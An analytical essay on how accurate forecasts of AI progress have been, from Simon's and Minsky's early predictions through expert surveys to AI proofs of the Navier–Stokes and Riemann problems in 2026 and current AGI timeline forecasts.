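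Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". The mathematician I. J. Good gave more exact dates and changed them several times.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
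|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov |
| Good, 1959: a "really useful artificial brain" | 1972–89 | Not by 1989 |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Not yet |
| Good, 1962: machines can tackle all the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Not by 1978 |
| Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | 1990s | Not by then |
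| Good, 1970: a machine far surpasses the cleverest person at everything intellectual | 1984–2004 | Not yet |

All six forecasts, made ten to about 30 years ahead, were too fast. They contradict the long-run half of Amara's law, under which such forecasts should have been too slow. But people remember these predictions because they failed so badly, so they are not a fair sample of what researchers expected.

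Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but thinks people often exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were. Simon's sentence from 1960 comes from a passage about which jobs he expected people to keep, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. He was wrong about what machines could do by 1980, but he was not predicting the end of human work.

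The most extreme quotation may be invented. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon alone for months. The quotation is too unreliable to count among Minsky's failed forecasts.

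Other researchers were more guarded. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years. A range that wide is almost certain to be right, but it doesn't show whether McCarthy was too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The best evidence on ordinary researchers is a 1972 poll in which Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Müller and Bostrom (2016) give somewhat lower percentages in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, but their figures add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of respondents rather than percentages.

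Nearly three-quarters of Michie's respondents correctly doubted that human-level AI would arrive by 1992, so the typical researcher was more cautious than Simon or Good. But most respondents expected it to arrive by 2022, and it did not. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly, the median date was about 2013, at least 13 years too early. The respondents' error on the 50-year forecast was in the opposite direction from the one Amara's law predicts.

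### Always 25 years away

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions, made over several decades, of when human-level AI would arrive. They found little difference between the dates given by experts and non-experts, or between recent predictions and those that had already failed. Müller and Bostrom, who cite this research, say that AI predictions cluster around 25 years away, no matter when people are asked.

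Even a flawless forecaster's predicted date can keep moving back while an event is pending, so a receding date does not by itself show that the forecasts were bad. The evidence against the forecasters is that human-level AI has still not arrived. If it really had an even chance of arriving in any 25-year period, the chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without it would be 16%. That is suggestive but not conclusive, because all the failed predictions of human-level AI, however many people made them, concern a single event that has not happened.

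Collections of such predictions also draw on only a few groups of people. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

Experts became much more cautious after the early predictions failed. According to Muehlhauser, few discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI, organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 19% chose within 50 years, 41% chose more than 50 years and 41% chose never. In Michie's earlier poll, 59%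 had expected human-level AI within 50 years, though his question set a less demanding standard and apparently did not offer "never" as an answer.

Some of the later forecasts have turned out too slow. In 2009, Baum and colleagues polled 21 people at a conference on AGI, a group likely to be optimistic. Their median date for an AI that could pass a school exam for nine-year-olds was 2030. GPT-4 could do that kind of schoolwork in 2023, apart from writing by hand. The group expected Nobel-level research by 2045, but AI has arguably already done research at that level in mathematics.

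Good's 1959 forecast and the school exam forecast both looked about 20 years ahead, but Good's was too fast and the later group's was too slow. The horizon therefore cannot explain the difference. The date of the forecast might explain it, but so might the subject, since they were forecasting different things.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made separate lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, which lets us compare one forecaster's accuracy at two horizons. Armstrong later asked volunteers to grade both lists. They judged more than half of the predictions for 2019 to be clearly false, a considerably worse result than for 2009. Kurzweil had rated his own predictions for 2009 as 86% correct, much higher than the volunteers did.

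In most of the predictions, Kurzweil named a technology that people would be using by a certain year, so a false prediction usually meant that he had expected the technology too soon. For example, he thought that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. His predictions for 20 years ahead were more prone to this error than those for ten, which is the opposite of the pattern Amara's law describes.

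Like other records of predictions, the gradings have the weakness of counting a technology that arrived years early as a simple success. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were also bolder than those for 2009. The results are good evidence that his 20-year predictions were too fast, but they can't show how much of the extra error came from the longer horizon and how much from the bolder predictions.

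### From chess to Go

After chess, Go seemed to be the next major obstacle for computers. A player has many more possible moves in Go, and it is harder to tell who is winning. In 1997, a few months after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years, or even longer, before a computer beat people at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later, in March 2016. Treated as a median forecast, Hut's remark was at least 81 years too slow.

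Experts also made shorter-range forecasts that were too slow. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take perhaps ten more years for a program to beat a top professional, though he said he didn't like to make predictions. A program did it in less than two years.

Simon and Coulom each predicted that a computer would beat the best human at a board game in about ten years, Simon at chess and Coulom at Go. Simon's forecast was 30 years too early and Coulom's was eight years too late. Simon wrote when the field was new and no AI forecast had yet missed its deadline, whereas Coulom had spent years watching Go programs improve by small steps. AlphaGo combined earlier programs' search methods with neural networks that had learned to judge positions. Extrapolating from the earlier programs would not have shown how much this would help.

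### Famous unsolved problems in mathematics

The most striking long-range forecast that proved too slow concerns mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for decades. The 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported by Grace and colleagues, asked when AI would be able to take a list of "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" and "solve one without more input from humans". The list could include the Millennium Prize Problems. The combined forecast was 27 years, or about 2050. Todd reports that by the December 2024 survey the expected date had moved later, to a median of about 2054.

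Murphy and colleagues asked the 2025 expert panel about an easier milestone, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 60% by 2040, and Aigazine reports a figure of 20% for 2030. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter above 81% and a quarter below 30%. Some sceptics argued that contest problems, which have known solutions, were a poor guide to problems that could take up a whole career. In June 2025, the Clay Institute's president had said that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of the prize problems.

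AI may have met the survey's milestone as early as May 2026, when it disproved the unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. One mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". They also bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

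On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's agents proved that it can. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the proof describes a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force. A vortex then spirals inward and spins faster as its core shrinks, until the flow develops a singularity, a point where the equations break down.

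The result has several kinds of status, which are easy to confuse:

| Aspect | Status |
|---|---|
| Correctness | A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs |
| The problem as Clay posed it | Solved, since the proof settles the two of its four versions that amount to a disproof |
| A fluid with no outside force | Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a proof on 20 November, but by the next day had not released a key calculation |
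| The $1 million prize | Not awarded, and OpenAI will not claim it |

*AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) explains that many mathematicians consider the version without an outside force to be the real problem. But the Clay Mathematics Institute's statement of the problem allows a disproof that uses a force, so a forecast that refers to the Millennium Prize Problem should follow that statement. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the process for awarding the prize "deliberately unhurried".

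Then, on 20 November, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls this a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects that reaching a full human understanding of the proof will be arduous.

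### What the forecasters had been asked

The two results fit some forecasting questions better than others. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes closely matches the wording of the researcher survey. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account of how it set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others. The agents reached their Navier–Stokes solution about 88 hours later, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the formal proof. According to Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, the company had not expected the agents to solve any of the problems, so even a forecast made a few days ahead was too slow.

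A dispute over credit makes it less clear whether the proof met the survey's condition, "without more input from humans". Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. OpenAI said that its agents had not seen the pair's unpublished work, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped to improve its models. Learning from people's work during training does not break the condition, since every language model does so, but human help with this particular proof would be a better reason to object.

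The Riemann hypothesis fits the survey's wording less well because a human contributed to the work. That November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. The work still easily meets the expert panel's wording, which required only substantial help from AI. So whether the panel's milestone was met does not depend on the dispute over Navier–Stokes.

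In a stricter question that is still open, Metaculus (2024) asked when an AI "operating independently" would settle a Millennium Prize Problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. The median forecast among 17 forecasters was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Journal publication can take years, so the official date could be much later than September 2026. Comparing that date with the forecast would measure the speed of mathematics journals as well as the speed of AI.

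The researcher survey's date errors are about −24 years for the 2023 forecast and −27 years for the December 2024 forecast. The survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so the true errors may be up to a year larger. They are larger still if the unit distance result counts.

The expert panel's error looks smaller because the panel gave probabilities for nearby dates, and a success it gave a 10% chance is surprising but not extraordinary. Todd had put the chance by December 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. The same forecaster could reasonably give both a median date of 2054 and a 7% or 10% chance by 2027, although the median sounds much worse.

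The panel's three probabilities also show that a single success can mislead. If the milestone counts as reached, the forecasts were 90 percentage points too low for 2027, 80 for 2030 and 40 for 2040. The error seems to shrink at longer horizons only because people give an event a higher chance when it has more time to happen.

### One early arrival among many open forecasts

If an event has the same chance of happening every year and its correct median wait is 30 years, it will happen within 21 months about 4% of the time. The mathematics milestone happened that soon after the December 2024 survey. Such an early result is strong evidence against a forecast chosen before anyone knew the outcome, but much weaker evidence if someone picked the most dramatic success from a long list.

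In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take more than ten years to solve a famous mathematics problem and to do five other tasks. The median forecasts for those five were 12 years for deriving the physical laws of a virtual world, 12 for replicating a machine-learning study, 17 for wiring a house, 19 for doing and writing up a machine-learning study, and 22 for proving publishable theorems. Even if all six medians were right, there would be a 53% chance that AI could do at least one of the tasks within three years, and about a 15% chance that it could do two or more. These estimates assume that the tasks are independent and that each has a constant yearly chance of being achieved.

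One success that comes much earlier than forecast is therefore about what one would expect from six good long-range forecasts. The mathematics forecasts look biased because so many of them were too slow. AI also beat forecasts for the Olympiad, the Putnam contest and FrontierMath. These successes are closely related, and together they are good evidence that people underestimated AI in mathematics, but they are weak evidence about whether the forecast for wiring a house is too slow.

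The early arrival also refutes some strong claims, such as that today's methods could never produce important new mathematics. But one case can't settle a claim about average bias, which depends on the other forecasts on the list. Because of censoring, those can so far only add examples of forecasts that were too slow.

The fairest test so far counts all 12 of the 2016 survey's most distant milestones, including those still pending. The researchers' forecasts for mathematics were decades too slow, but their long-range forecasts taken together were about right or slightly too slow over the first ten years.

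### Long-range forecasts of other things

Studies of technology forecasts in general suggest that long-range forecasts are unreliable, but they don't show that these forecasts are usually too slow. Fye and coworkers found that success rates fell at horizons over ten years. This is consistent with the record in AI, where Simon and Hut both missed by decades, but in opposite directions.

Users of PredictionBook, a website where anyone could register forecasts on any subject, made 1,369 forecasts with horizons of more than five years that later resolved. Events happened less often than the users expected, and the gap grew with the horizon. For technology, such a gap would mean expecting too much change over the long run, the reverse of Amara's law. But the questions covered everything from oil prices to users' own lives, and most were about whether something new would happen, which encourages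 people to overestimate its chances.

PredictionBook forecasts made more than five years ahead had a better (lower) Brier score than those made less than a year ahead, at 0.140 against 0.162. This is probably because users chose easier questions for the distant future, such as whether something very improbable would happen, rather than because people predict the distant future more accurately. In AI, long-range questions may instead be harder than short-range ones, because those that attract the most attention concern the hardest achievements.

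### The expert panel's dates for AGI

The expert panel's latest forecasts for AGI cannot be scored yet. In its survey of April and May 2026, the panel estimated when most of its members would agree that AGI existed. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

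The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it happens by then, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition people often leave out when they quote the date. Including the experts' 20% chance that it does not, their figures imply a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median around 2057. This is approximate because the median probability and the median dates may come from different people.

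In Müller and Bostrom's survey of 170 experts in 2012 and 2013, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2040. That survey set a much lower standard than the panel's, requiring only that machines do most human professions as well as a typical person. The panel's later median therefore doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become more pessimistic after 13 years of rapid progress. Both medians are also roughly 25 years from the date of the survey, like the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied.

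The panel will also decide the outcome, since the question resolves when more than half of its members agree that AGI exists. People may disagree for years about whether a system meets the definition, as they already do about some of the 2016 milestones. If a majority agreed in 2032, the experts' median would have been at least 18 years too late. If there were still no agreement in 2039, that would count only slightly against the experts, because their own figures gave an 80% chance that the question would still be open.
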